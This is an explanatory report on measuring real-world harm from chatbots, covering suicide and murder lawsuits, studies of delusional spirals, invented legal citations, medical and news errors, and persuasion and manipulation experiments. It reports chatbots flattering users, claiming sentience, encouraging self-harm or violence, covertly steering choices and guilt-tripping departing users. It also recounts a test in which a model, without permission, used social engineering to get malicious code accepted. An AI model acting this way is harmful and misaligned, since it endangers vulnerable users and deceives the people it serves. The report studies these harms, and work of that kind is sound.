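Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its founders and Google in October 2024 over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer III. Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother’s Lawsuit Over Suicide* (2025) reports that the companies failed to show, at that early stage, that constitutional protection of free speech barred the suit. Character.AI said it would keep fighting the case and had safety features to protect minors, and Google strongly disagreed with the decision. According to K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026), the court also treated the app as a product, which allows claims under the strict rules for defective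 goods. But judges assume at this stage that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the ruling doesn't show that the chatbot caused the death. Tech Justice Law, which helped bring the case, still listed it as active on 18 February 2026, and a settlement would end it without a finding on the cause.

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025. In a post that day, OpenAI said its priority was "making sure ChatGPT doesn’t make a hard moment worse", as quoted by Watwe (2025) in *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), an order of 3 February, coordinated the Raine case with 11 others and paused them until a judge could take charge. OpenAI supported coordination, while the Raines opposed it. Lanier Law Firm's *Rachel Lanier Appointed Co-Lead Counsel in California ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation*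 later counted 19 coordinated cases. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (1 December 2026) describes families still waiting to learn whether the law can hold the company responsible.

A federal suit shows how one set of conversations can raise two causal questions. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. His estate alleges that ChatGPT had validated his belief that she was spying on him. OpenAI asked the judge to halt the suit in favor of the coordinated state proceeding, but he refused. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* quotes the judge's reasoning that whether the chatbot caused Adams's death is "not necessarily coextensive" with whether it caused Soelberg's. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* adds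 that a company may have known about the risk of one kind of death but not the other.

On 13 and 14 October 2026, OpenAI faced 13 new complaints. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, count eight from state attorneys general, four from individuals and a proposed class action over children's data. The states mainly allege that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful. A state could probably prove that OpenAI misled consumers without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular death. The eight state complaints also share lawyers and long identical passages, so they aren't independent pieces of evidence.

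Verdicts will also be an imperfect guide to causation. OpenAI argues, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, that it could not have known what the Florida State University gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. It could win on those grounds even if the shooting would not have happened without ChatGPT. Civil courts also generally require only that a claim is more likely true than not. If the evidence in each of 20 cases made it 60% likely that a chatbot caused the harm, all 20 families could win, although we would expect chatbots to have caused only 12 of the harms.

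### What lawsuits can and can't show

Lawsuits give access to evidence that journalists and database editors rarely see. Families can file complete chat logs, courts can order companies to hand over internal documents, and witnesses testify under oath. The lawyers who asked for coordination expected to question at least 20 company employees, 15 experts and 25 other witnesses to prepare the first eight cases. If the cases settle, much of this evidence may never become public.

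Complaints and petitions give only one side's account, however, and can contain mistakes. The lawyers' petition gives Joshua Enneking's age at death as 32 in one place and 26 in another. It also attributes all five deaths among the first eight cases, including Adam Raine's, to "AI-related delusional disorder, suicidal ideation, and death". This is a standard phrase, not a diagnosis, so a researcher who counted delusions from these summaries could easily overcount them.

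The cases are also a highly selected sample. A family must find the chat logs, blame the chatbot, want to sue and persuade a lawyer that the case might win. All of the first eight cases involve GPT-4o and harms from April 2025 onwards. GPT-4o may have been unusually dangerous, but lawyers also have a reason to choose similar cases, because courts coordinate cases that have facts in common. The same firms filed seven of the eight on a single day and were investigating dozens of other potential claimants.

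Coroners investigate deaths without deciding who should pay, so their findings could avoid some of these problems. In 2022 a London coroner concluded that online content had contributed "in a more than minimal way" to the death of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old who had seen a lot of self-harm material on social media. None of the incident records, hospital studies or court documents discussed so far contains a comparable finding about a chatbot. Such a finding would be informative, but it wouldn't show that the person would have lived without the chatbot. US national statistics can't identify deaths involving chatbots either, because American death certificates have no standard field for chatbot use.

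### Inside 19 delusional spirals

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, March 2026) closely examines chat logs provided by 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically, or by their families. Some answered a survey, and others came through the Human Line Project. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o.

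The team drew up 28 codes, such as "chatbot claims to be sentient" and "user expresses suicidal thoughts", and had a language model apply them to every message. People checked a sample of 560 results and agreed with the model on 77.9% of them. The model was less reliable on some sensitive topics. Human readers confirmed only 82 of the 133 messages it flagged as expressing violent thoughts.

More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic. In 37.5% of them, the chatbot told users that they or their ideas had grand significance, and in 21.2% it presented itself as sentient. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their own messages.

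Human readers also confirmed that users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or assisted it in 9.9%, or about seven. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbots discouraged violence in 16.7% of cases and encouraged it in 33.3%. (One passage in the paper gives the share encouraged as 17%, apparently a mix-up of the two figures.) One of the 19 users died by suicide while exchanging messages with a chatbot.

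The logs show that the chatbots behaved badly, but not that this behaviour caused the delusions, because the study has no logs from unharmed users. In 18 of the 19 logs, the chatbot claimed or implied that it was sentient. The table shows how the interpretation of this figure depends on how often chatbots did the same in a hypothetical comparison group of 19 equally heavy users who came to no harm.

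| Unharmed users whose chatbot seemed to claim sentience | Odds ratio | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 18 of 19 | 1 | No link with harm |
| 12 of 19 | 10.5 | A strong link |
| 5 of 19 | 50 | A very strong link |

Even when a chatbot's messages are strongly linked to a user's beliefs or behavior, either could be causing the other. Chatbots adapt to their users, so someone who already believes that an AI is conscious will prompt more messages that agree. After a user expressed romantic interest, for example, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to do the same within three messages. After a romantic message from either side, conversations also continued for more than twice as many messages. Romantic replies may keep people talking, but people who are already attached to a chatbot may both invite such replies and talk for longer.

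The researchers also removed logs that showed no sign of delusions, so we can't tell from the study how often similar conversations end harmlessly. They had no diagnoses or medical outcomes, and they acknowledge their sample isn't representative. Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues (2026) add in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* that two people can write similar things in very different states of mind, and that the patients at highest risk sometimes say the least.

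### Lives saved and lives lost

In the survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, 3% said that the chatbot had halted their suicidal thoughts. Such accounts of benefit need the same scrutiny as accounts of harm. The thoughts might have passed anyway, and a survey can't reach anyone who died. Moore and colleagues cite stronger evidence from a randomised trial of adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders. Those who used a specially designed therapy chatbot improved more than those on a waiting list, who got no treatment. But the trial doesn't show how ChatGPT affects someone who is suicidal.

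*Gross harm* is the number of people a chatbot harmed, and *net harm* is that number minus the number of people it saved from the same outcome. The two can lead to opposite conclusions, as these invented figures for suicides show.

| | Deaths caused | Deaths prevented | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current chatbot | 40 | 50 | 10 fewer deaths |
| Version that refuses to discuss suicide | 10 | 15 | 5 fewer deaths |
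| Version that listens and finds help sooner | 10 | 50 | 40 fewer deaths |

Five more people would die with the version that refuses to discuss suicide than with the current chatbot, but that version would look like a great improvement because incident databases and lawsuits cover only the deaths a chatbot causes. There is some evidence for this risk. Morrin and colleagues point out that people often improve while talking to a crisis line and that a sudden disconnection can interrupt this, although they caution that this doesn't prove any particular chatbot rule harmful.

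Helping one person doesn't undo the harm a chatbot did to another, so courts have good reason to look at gross harm. A government considering a ban would also need to know the net harm, after subtracting the benefits. National suicide rates reflect only the net effect, so an unchanged rate could mean that chatbots have no effect on suicide or that they prevent as many suicides as they cause.

### Studies that could show cause

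Researchers could compare each person's periods of heavy and light chatbot use. Suppose 100 people enter hospital with psychosis during a year, and each of them used a chatbot heavily for ten weeks and lightly for the other 42. If heavy use made no difference, about 19 of the 100 admissions would fall in the heavy weeks (100 × 10 / 52). If 30 do, the weekly admission rate is 1.8 times as high during heavy use (30/10 against 70/42).

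This *self-controlled* design rules out explanations that stay the same over the year, such as family history or a long-standing illness, but not ones that change, such as a lost job or a week without sleep. The early stages of psychosis could also lead people to use chatbots more. Researchers could reduce this problem by dating each case from the first symptoms instead of the hospital admission, if patients or relatives accurately remember when the symptoms began. For suicides, researchers could compare chatbot use in the last week of life with use in earlier weeks, but a growing crisis could still explain both the use and the death.

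Researchers could also follow a large group of users and link their chat logs to their medical records. Morrin and colleagues propose that clinicians report suspected cases and that patients donate their logs and consent to having them linked to their records. Researchers could then see whether certain kinds of replies came before hospital admissions, self-harm or changes in medication. To estimate a rate, they would also need logs from people who stayed well, but people who agree to share private conversations may differ from those who refuse. Outcomes more common than suicide, such as emergency visits, would be easier to study.

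Experiments can avoid many of these problems by randomly assigning people to different versions of a chatbot. Morrin and colleagues suggest supervised, low-risk studies that vary how sycophantic a chatbot is and measure participants' certainty, whether they still consider contrary evidence, and how they sleep that night. An ethical experiment could not continue until participants became psychotic, so researchers would have to show separately that these early changes lead to illness.

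Companies sometimes create *natural experiments* by changing their products. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 for everyone, then quickly restored access for paying users after complaints. Researchers with health data on paying and free users could compare how rates of health problems changed in each group.

| Psychiatric emergencies per 100,000 users per month | Before | After | Change |
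|---|---|---|---|
| Free users, who lost GPT-4o | 20 | 15 | −5 |
| Paying users, who could still choose it | 18 | 16 | −2 |

The fall of two among paying users reflects changes that affected everyone, such as the season or news coverage. The other three would be the effect of losing GPT-4o if the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. That is uncertain, because people who pay for a chatbot may be more attached to it, and some paying users switched to GPT-5 anyway. The result would also compare using GPT-4o with using another chatbot, rather than with using none.

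An age limit allows something closer to a comparison with having no chatbot. Moore and colleagues note that Character.AI announced an end to open-ended roleplay for users under 18. Researchers could compare people just below that age with people just above it, who should be similar in most other ways. But some 17-year-olds will lie about their age or move to another app, so the measured effect of losing access would be smaller than the true one.

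## How often do false answers cause real harm?

People can often check whether a chatbot's answer was false, but most false answers do no damage, and the few that do are hard to find. This differs from suicide and psychosis, where it is hard to separate the chatbot's effect from everything else in a person's life.

### From a false answer to a loss

A false answer causes harm only if the user believes it and acts on it, nobody catches the mistake in time, and someone loses money, health or something else of value as a result. The harm rate is therefore the product of five probabilities, each measured among the cases that got through the previous step. The table shows this calculation for a million questions to each of two invented chatbots.

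| Step | Older chatbot | Cases left | Newer chatbot | Cases left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answer is false | 5% | 50,000 | 2.5% | 25,000 |
| The user believes it | 60% | 30,000 | 90% | 22,500 |
| The user acts on it | 20% | 6,000 | 20% | 4,500 |
| Nobody catches the mistake in time | 25% | 1,500 | 50% | 2,250 |
| The mistake is costly | 10% | 150 | 10% | 225 |

The newer chatbot gives half as many false answers but causes 50% more harm, because people trust it more and check it less.

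Benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models, usually measure only the first step, and even that result depends heavily on the test. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) cites an earlier study in which models gave false answers to between 58% (GPT-4) and 88% (Llama 2) of questions about federal court cases. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) asked eight successive free versions of ChatGPT to draft legal documents from 92 prompts, and checked more than 8,000 citations. The GPT-3.5 versions invented about 25% of their citations, the best version of GPT-4o invented 1.23%, and GPT-5.1 invented 6.57%. GPT-3.5 had a much lower error rate in this test than the more advanced GPT-4 had in the earlier study, probably because a model drafting a document can choose famous cases, while quiz questions can be about obscure ones.

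The error rate per citation also differs from the error rate per document. The test documents averaged about 11 citations. If errors occurred at random, a document of that length would have a 13% chance of containing at least one invented case at GPT-4o's rate, and a 53% chance at GPT-5.1's. The real chances are probably lower because errors tend to cluster, but newer models cite more cases per document, which raises the chances.

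### Errors that judges write down

Court filings are the best-recorded example of what happens after a false answer. Anyone with access to a legal database can check whether a cited case exists, and judges often describe invented ones in public decisions. Liu and colleagues found that invented citations were rare before chatbots, so the base rate is close to zero. This makes an invented citation much easier to attribute to AI than a suicide is.

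Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, began collecting these decisions in April 2025. He finds them through referrals and targeted searches, and uses software to extract and tag the details. His *AI Hallucination Cases* includes a decision if the court found or implied that someone relied on material an AI had made up. He also includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed, which he describes as a judgment call.

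One of the first entries is Mata v. Avianca, a 2023 case in New York. Two lawyers filed a document citing at least six court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the other side questioned the decisions, the lawyers produced copies, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

The database contains only errors that somebody caught. If a judge relied on an invented precedent and ruled the wrong way, the case would enter the database only if someone noticed later. The recorded harms are therefore mostly wasted time and penalties, and the database may leave out the most serious harm, an unjust ruling that nobody questions.

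Even when a court flags a non-existent case, the role of AI isn't always certain. Law360 Canada describes a search that found 111 Canadian decisions from January 2024 to March 2026 in which courts flagged such cases. The courts found or presumed that AI was responsible in 82 of them and did not establish the source in the other 29. If the courts were right about the 82, AI was responsible in between 74% and 100% of the 111 decisions.

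### Is the number of cases falling?

The database had reached 2,334 cases when Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, profiled Charlotin in late November. For the United States, Langham (2026), in *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents*, gives a breakdown by year:

| Year | US cases | With a fine or other monetary sanction | With a disciplinary referral |
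|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 11 | Not given | Not given |
| 2024 | 37 | Not given | Not given |
| 2025 | 524 | 97 (19%) | 59 (11%) |
| 2026, to 27 July | 668 | 58 (9%) | 21 (3%) |

Recorded cases grew 48-fold between 2023 and 2025, while the share of citations that ChatGPT invented in the drafting test fell from about 25% to between 1% and 7%. More people were using chatbots for legal work, and judges had learned to look for invented citations. Also, Charlotin started his search in 2025, so he may have missed more early decisions than recent ones.

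In 2026 the trend seemed to reverse. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better AI models and tools. But the counts for recent quarters are incomplete, because decisions can take months to reach the database.

Older totals give a rough idea of the delay. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* reported 712 decisions in the database around the end of 2025. The database now has 1,390 cases from 2026 and 944 from earlier years, so about a quarter of the earlier cases were probably missing at the time. If the same share of third-quarter cases is missing now, the true number for that quarter is about 500, and cases did not fall between the first quarter and the third.

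The database's growth rate also supports a real decline. It fell from about five cases a day between mid-May and 10 October to about 3.4 a day from then until Robert's article, though that could reflect how much time Charlotin spent searching. In Britain, a separate tracker of confirmed and suspected cases rose from 76 on 3 September (Lee, *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*, 2026) to 100 on 28 October (Lee, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, 2026). Almost a quarter of its entries arrived in those eight weeks, which doesn't look like a decline. A worldwide fall is plausible, but it will take several months to learn how large it was.

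### Who gets caught, and what it costs them

Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, downloaded the database in October 2026 and counted 1,492 American entries. People representing themselves accounted for 885 (59%) and lawyers for 587 (39%). Lawyers probably file far more documents, so an invented citation may be much more likely in a document from someone without a lawyer. But nobody knows how many documents each group prepared with AI, so we can't tell from these counts which group uses it more carelessly. Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* examined 114 cases involving lawyers and found that the overwhelming majority worked alone or in small firms. Those lawyers may check less, use AI more, or have less help.

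Sanctions give a rough measure of severity. Vaquill found a dollar amount in 158 of the 587 entries involving lawyers. The median was $3,000 and the largest was $110,204, in the Oregon case Couvrette v. Wisnovsky. These amounts include some payments towards the other side's legal fees. Langham's figures suggest that most cases end without a financial penalty, although some of the 2026 cases may still lead to one.

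A sanction reflects the person's conduct as well as the damage the error did. In Fletcher v. Experian, a federal appeals court ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have imposed less if she had been more forthcoming. Charlotin told Bloomberg Government that many of the self-represented people whom courts fine also bring repeated, groundless lawsuits (*Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs*). The database has no column for the hours judges and opposing lawyers spent looking for nonexistent cases, or for what a client lost because of a bad argument. A tenant who loses a home after citing an invented case might appear as an entry with no penalty, though the tenant might also have lost with real citations.

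### How many filings did AI help to write?

LexBlog's *What AI hallucinations in law actually are* divides 955 documented American cases by the roughly 40 million lawsuits filed since January 2023. This gives about one case per 41,000 lawsuits, and an even lower rate per document, since those lawsuits contain 200 million documents. LexBlog warns that the count includes only errors that somebody caught. The denominator is also too broad, because most of the documents were probably written without AI, and many contain no legal argument. We need the number of filings that people prepared with AI. The table uses invented shares of AI-prepared filings to show how much the rate depends on this number.

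| Share of filings prepared with AI | Number of filings | Documented cases per 100,000 such filings |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 million | 48 |
| 10% | 20 million | 4.8 |
| 30% | 60 million | 1.6 |

If courts noticed and wrote about only one in 100 of the affected filings, each rate would be 100 times as high, and the one in the middle row would be about 0.5%.

Researchers have tried to estimate how often people use AI to write court filings by looking for signs of it in complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit. The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution* reports a study that found AI-generated text in one in five complaints in American federal courts. *The New Pro Se* (2026) uses a different method and finds a net increase of 9.8% in complaints that look AI-drafted, or 13.9% among those not written on a standard form. Stanford researchers found signs of AI in more than a third of the 2026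 complaints they examined in Santa Clara County, California.

These estimates could easily be wrong. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* (2026) reports that one detector flagged from 10% to 98% of the same complaints, depending on its settings. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* cites research in which paraphrasing the text cut a detector's accuracy from 70.3% to 4.6%. The Stanford team calibrated its own method on filings from Charlotin's database, so the method may miss careful users whose documents look different. Complaints also tend to cite few cases, and AI use could be more or less common in briefs that cite many.

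A random audit would avoid most of these problems. Researchers could draw several thousand briefs, look up every citation and calculate the share of briefs that contain an invented one, whether or not a judge noticed. Software could do much of the looking up. In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu and colleagues report that their system found all the non-existent citations they had planted in test documents. But the scores in their full paper imply that roughly six in ten of its alarms across all types of error were false. About a quarter of the test citations contained an error. Errors are less common in real briefs, so a larger share of the alarms would be false, and people would have to check every alarm.

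Charlotin concludes that there aren't that many cases, "all things considered". That seems reasonable for the cases courts have documented, but without an audit we can't say whether it also applies to errors in filings that nobody checked.

### Two medical cases

In medicine, it can be hard to establish even the first step from error to harm, as two cases from 2025 show.

Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk described the first in *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence*, published in a medical journal. A 60-year-old man wanted to remove chloride, a component of table salt, from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced the salt with sodium bromide he bought online. Three months later he went to hospital, convinced that his neighbor was poisoning him, and began to hallucinate. Doctors diagnosed bromide poisoning, and he recovered over about three weeks. His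 delusions came from the bromide rather than from a chatbot agreeing with him, so counting his case as AI-associated psychosis would be misleading.

The doctors never saw his conversation. When they asked an older version of ChatGPT what could replace chloride, its reply included bromide and noted that context mattered, but gave no specific health warning. Bromide can replace chloride in some uses, such as cleaning, so a benchmark might mark that reply as correct even though applying it to food is dangerous.

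The other case is that of Scott Winters, the Florida pastor whose lawsuit was mentioned earlier. According to the AI Incident Database, he alleges that GPT-4o attributed his worsening dizziness and pain to less serious causes, recommended staying still at home and discouraged him from going to hospital. He entered hospital on 13 July 2025 with large clots in both lungs. He claims that the delay and the inactivity both contributed to his condition.

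| Step | Bromide poisoning | Blood clots in the lungs |
|---|---|---|
| False answer | Likely, but the doctors had no chat log | Alleged in a lawsuit |
| Belief and action | He took bromide for three months | He allegedly delayed treatment and stayed inactive |
| Mistake caught | In hospital | In hospital |
| Cost | About three weeks in hospital | A life-threatening illness and alleged lasting harm |
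| Likely outcome without the chatbot | No poisoning, unless he found the idea elsewhere | Possibly the same clots, treated sooner |

The bromide case is stronger evidence of causation than the lung clot case, because very few people would eat sodium bromide by coincidence. Blood clots in the lungs are common enough that many chatbot users would develop them anyway, and some of those users would put off seeing a doctor even without a chatbot's advice.

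### What happens when patients ask?

The best evidence on rates comes from studies that observe people using chatbots, but each study covers only some of the steps between a false answer and harm. Reiter's *Real-world safety and harms from patient-facing LLMs* describes a 2026 trial in which 100 real patients used a Google medical chatbot before an appointment. Doctors watched the conversations and could stop any that seemed dangerous. They stopped none, but in three cases they gave the patient extra safety information or corrected a minor false answer.

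Even if the true rate of dangerous conversations were 3%, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none among 100 patients. So the trial can't rule out a rate that would affect very many people if millions used the chatbot. It also tested a specialized system under supervision, and because of the doctors' corrections, we can't know what those three patients would otherwise have done.

Bean and colleagues ran a larger trial with 1,298 British adults who pretended to be ill (*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, 2026). They gave participants descriptions of medical problems and asked what the cause might be and where to seek help. Some used a chatbot, and the others used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

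| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots given the full description | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same chatbots | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no better than those without one. The chatbots would have looked almost perfect at naming conditions on a benchmark that gave them full descriptions, but most of that ability disappeared when ordinary people had to describe a problem and interpret the replies. The result doesn't show that chatbots increased harm, since the comparison group also made many mistakes. Reiter cautions that pretend patients may behave differently from real ones, who care more about the answer and often already know something about their illness.

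It is also hard to measure outside a laboratory how often people believe false answers and act on them. In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (2025), Shekar and colleagues showed 300 people medical answers written by doctors or by AI. Participants trusted AI answers that physicians had rated as inaccurate about as much as they trusted the doctors' answers, and many said they would follow the inaccurate advice. But they were answering a survey, and a person with real symptoms might first ask a relative, read the leaflet in a medicine box or call a pharmacist.

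None of these studies tracked real users of an ordinary chatbot from a wrong answer to a bad outcome. Multiplying percentages from different studies wouldn't make up for this, because the people who receive wrong answers in one study aren't the people who decide whether to act on them in another.

### Wrong answers about the news

A large study has measured errors in chatbots' answers about news, but almost no research has measured the resulting harm. In October 2025 the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, published *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions about the news and assessed about 3,000 answers. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, serious problems with sources in 31%, and major problems with accuracy, such as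 invented or outdated information, in 20%. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* compared eight AI search engines and found that all of them were bad at citing news.

The 20% figure is closest to a rate of false answers, although it covers only questions the journalists chose and chatbots that companies have since updated. It can't be converted into a harm rate. One answer in the audit named Pope Francis as the current pope after he had died, which would embarrass a student but rarely cost anyone money. Another misstated changes to a law on disposable vapes, which could lead a shopkeeper to break the law. Each counts as one inaccurate answer. The audit also didn't examine what anyone did with the answers, and many users would see the correct facts elsewhere before acting.

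### Losses too small to report

A false answer can also lead someone to waste a train ticket, buy the wrong spare part or spend an afternoon on a form they didn't need. Suppose that one in 100 of a billion users loses $20 this way in a year. Ten million people would lose $200 million in total, but each loss would be too small for a lawsuit or a newspaper article. Most people would blame themselves or never learn that the answer was wrong, so few cases would pass even the first filters between a harm and a database entry. If one in a million of these losses were recorded, the database would gain ten entries, probably for the strangest cases, such as the couple stranded in Japan.

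A survey could ask a random sample of users what false answers had cost them in the past month. Users could report losses they had noticed, such as a wasted train ticket, but not a refund they never claimed because they still believed a chatbot that wrongly told them they weren't entitled to it. To find those unnoticed losses, researchers would have to check a sample of real answers and then ask the people who received them what they did next.

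## How often does manipulation by chatbots cause real harm?

Manipulation by a chatbot can be harder for a user to check than a doubtful answer, because there may be no facts to look up, only a decision that felt like the user's own.

### Why manipulation leaves no record

People who see through manipulation can resist it, so the people it affects most are often the least able to report it.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) measured how many people notice when a chatbot steers them toward sponsored products. The researchers asked 2,012 regular readers of e-books to choose one from a large catalog, a fifth of which they had secretly designated as sponsored. Among people who used a search engine that ranked sponsored books near the top, 22.4% chose one, about what chance would produce. When a chatbot tried to persuade people to choose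 sponsored books, 61.2% did, and only 22.3% noticed any bias. When the researchers told the chatbot to hide its aim, 40.7% chose a sponsored book and 14.6% noticed any bias. Even if everyone who noticed had complained, a record of complaints would have missed 85% of the people the chatbot tried to steer while hiding its aim.

Manipulation also seldom happens on one identifiable date, so incident databases can miss it. The man who died on his way to meet "Big sis Billie" is in the AI Incident Database because he had a fatal fall on a particular day. If he had stayed at home and gone on believing that she was real, there would probably be no entry. Lawsuits allege that chatbots made people emotionally dependent, but usually after a death or a breakdown.

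Much of the material on deception in the databases is about people who use AI to deceive others. In Atherton's roundup for May to July 2026, scams and impersonation accounted for more than twice as many new incidents as chatbots and interpersonal, self-harm or violence risks. The real-world examples in *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, are similar. They include state-linked groups that invent identities to get IT jobs, and extremists who use AI to recruit more people.

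In such cases a person does the deceiving, and the victim may never have used a chatbot, so dividing these incidents by the number of chatbot users would not show how often chatbots manipulate the people who talk to them. The AI Security Institute also describes a case from its own testing in which an AI model acted without permission. While trying to solve a cybersecurity challenge, the model used social engineering to try to get the maintainer of an open-source project, who was an outsider rather than a user, to accept malicious code.

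### Persuasion by argument and by lies

With so few usable records, experiments are the best substitute, but many measure persuasion in general, which includes honest argument. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with an AI or a human persuader, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

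| Persuader | Change in agreement compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| AI | About 13 points |
| Elite debaters, after coaching on how the AI had beaten them | 9.7 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Ordinary people | 4.7 points |

The AI's advantage over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a human. It then made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, which suggests that it had persuaded people largely by supplying more information.

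In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a control group, professional canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

Most of this is persuasion rather than manipulation, because the researchers told the AI to rely on information. But participants didn't know whether they were talking to a person or a machine, and some of the claims were false. Inaccurate claims were about as closely linked to changes of opinion as accurate ones. People also couldn't tell when a persuader was misleading them. Their sense that it had "lied or made things up" had a correlation of only 0.05 with the share of its claims that were inaccurate.

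Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested deliberate deceit, which is manipulation by any definition. 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that was told to argue for or against it and allowed to lie. When the AI argued for the theory, it substantially raised people's belief in it. These people also rated the AI as more informative, and reported more trust in AI, than people whose AI argued against the theory.

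These experiments show what a chatbot can do when instructed, but they don't measure how often chatbots lie to their users. A later correction undid the damage. Telling the AI to give only accurate information greatly weakened its case for the conspiracy theories, and one model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote them.

Honest argument doesn't seem to need concealment to persuade people. *Just the Facts* (2026) reports an experiment in which an AI tried to talk people out of conspiracy beliefs. Telling people in advance that the AI would try to persuade them didn't detectably weaken the effect, but stopping it from using evidence and counterarguments did. Treating the whole effect in a typical persuasion study as manipulation would therefore be a mistake.

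### Eight weeks of hidden argument

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested AI persuasion under conditions closer to everyday use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against each person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally.

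| Group | Change in attitude (standard deviations) | Equivalent on a two-option policy question |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | Comparison group | Comparison group |
| Chatbot that argued covertly for eight weeks | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| Ordinary chatbot, then one openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

The openly persuasive conversation was persuasion, but the covert chatbot counts as manipulation here because it deceived users about its purpose, even if its arguments were sound.

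The two groups probably also heard very different amounts of argument, so the result doesn't show that hidden influence works less well than open influence. The open conversation was about the policy from the start, whereas the covert chatbot had to wait for the user to bring it up. Someone who mostly asks a chatbot for recipes would hear few arguments about economic policy in eight weeks.

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracy, because chatbots can't force people into openly persuasive conversations. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, similarly argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. This argument is convincing for politics but applies less to shopping or companionship. People who ask a chatbot which book to choose have already brought up the subject it might steer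 them on. In the e-book experiment, covert steering had a much larger effect.

Tadepalli (2026) goes further in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, arguing that there is no evidence that AI's persuasive power in studies carries over to the real world. A lack of visible cases is weak evidence that manipulation is rare, because people seldom notice it. The eight-week experiment is better evidence because it measured users' opinions whether or not they noticed being influenced, but it covered only one kind of influence.

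### When users say goodbye

Companion apps sell conversation with an artificial friend or partner, and many earn more when people keep talking. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested how six popular apps respond when a user tries to leave, running 200 tests on each app. In each test, the user said goodbye after four exchanges, and two of the researchers judged whether the app's reply was manipulative.

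| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The apps' average rate of manipulative replies to goodbyes is 37.4% for the first five apps and 31.2% for all six. The first figure is the study's headline result, but it gives every app the same weight. Across those five apps, the share of all goodbyes that get a manipulative reply could be anywhere from 13.5% to 59%, depending on which apps people use most.

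GPT-4o, an AI model that the researchers had told to act like a person, played the users in what the paper's abstract calls "1,200 real farewells". Real users might get different replies, especially after months with the same companion.

The definition of manipulation was broad too. About a third of the manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon, as in "You're leaving already?", which a friend might also say. Without these replies, the rate for the five apps would be about 25%. Other replies were harder to defend. One companion claimed to exist solely for the user, and another described grabbing the user by the arm.

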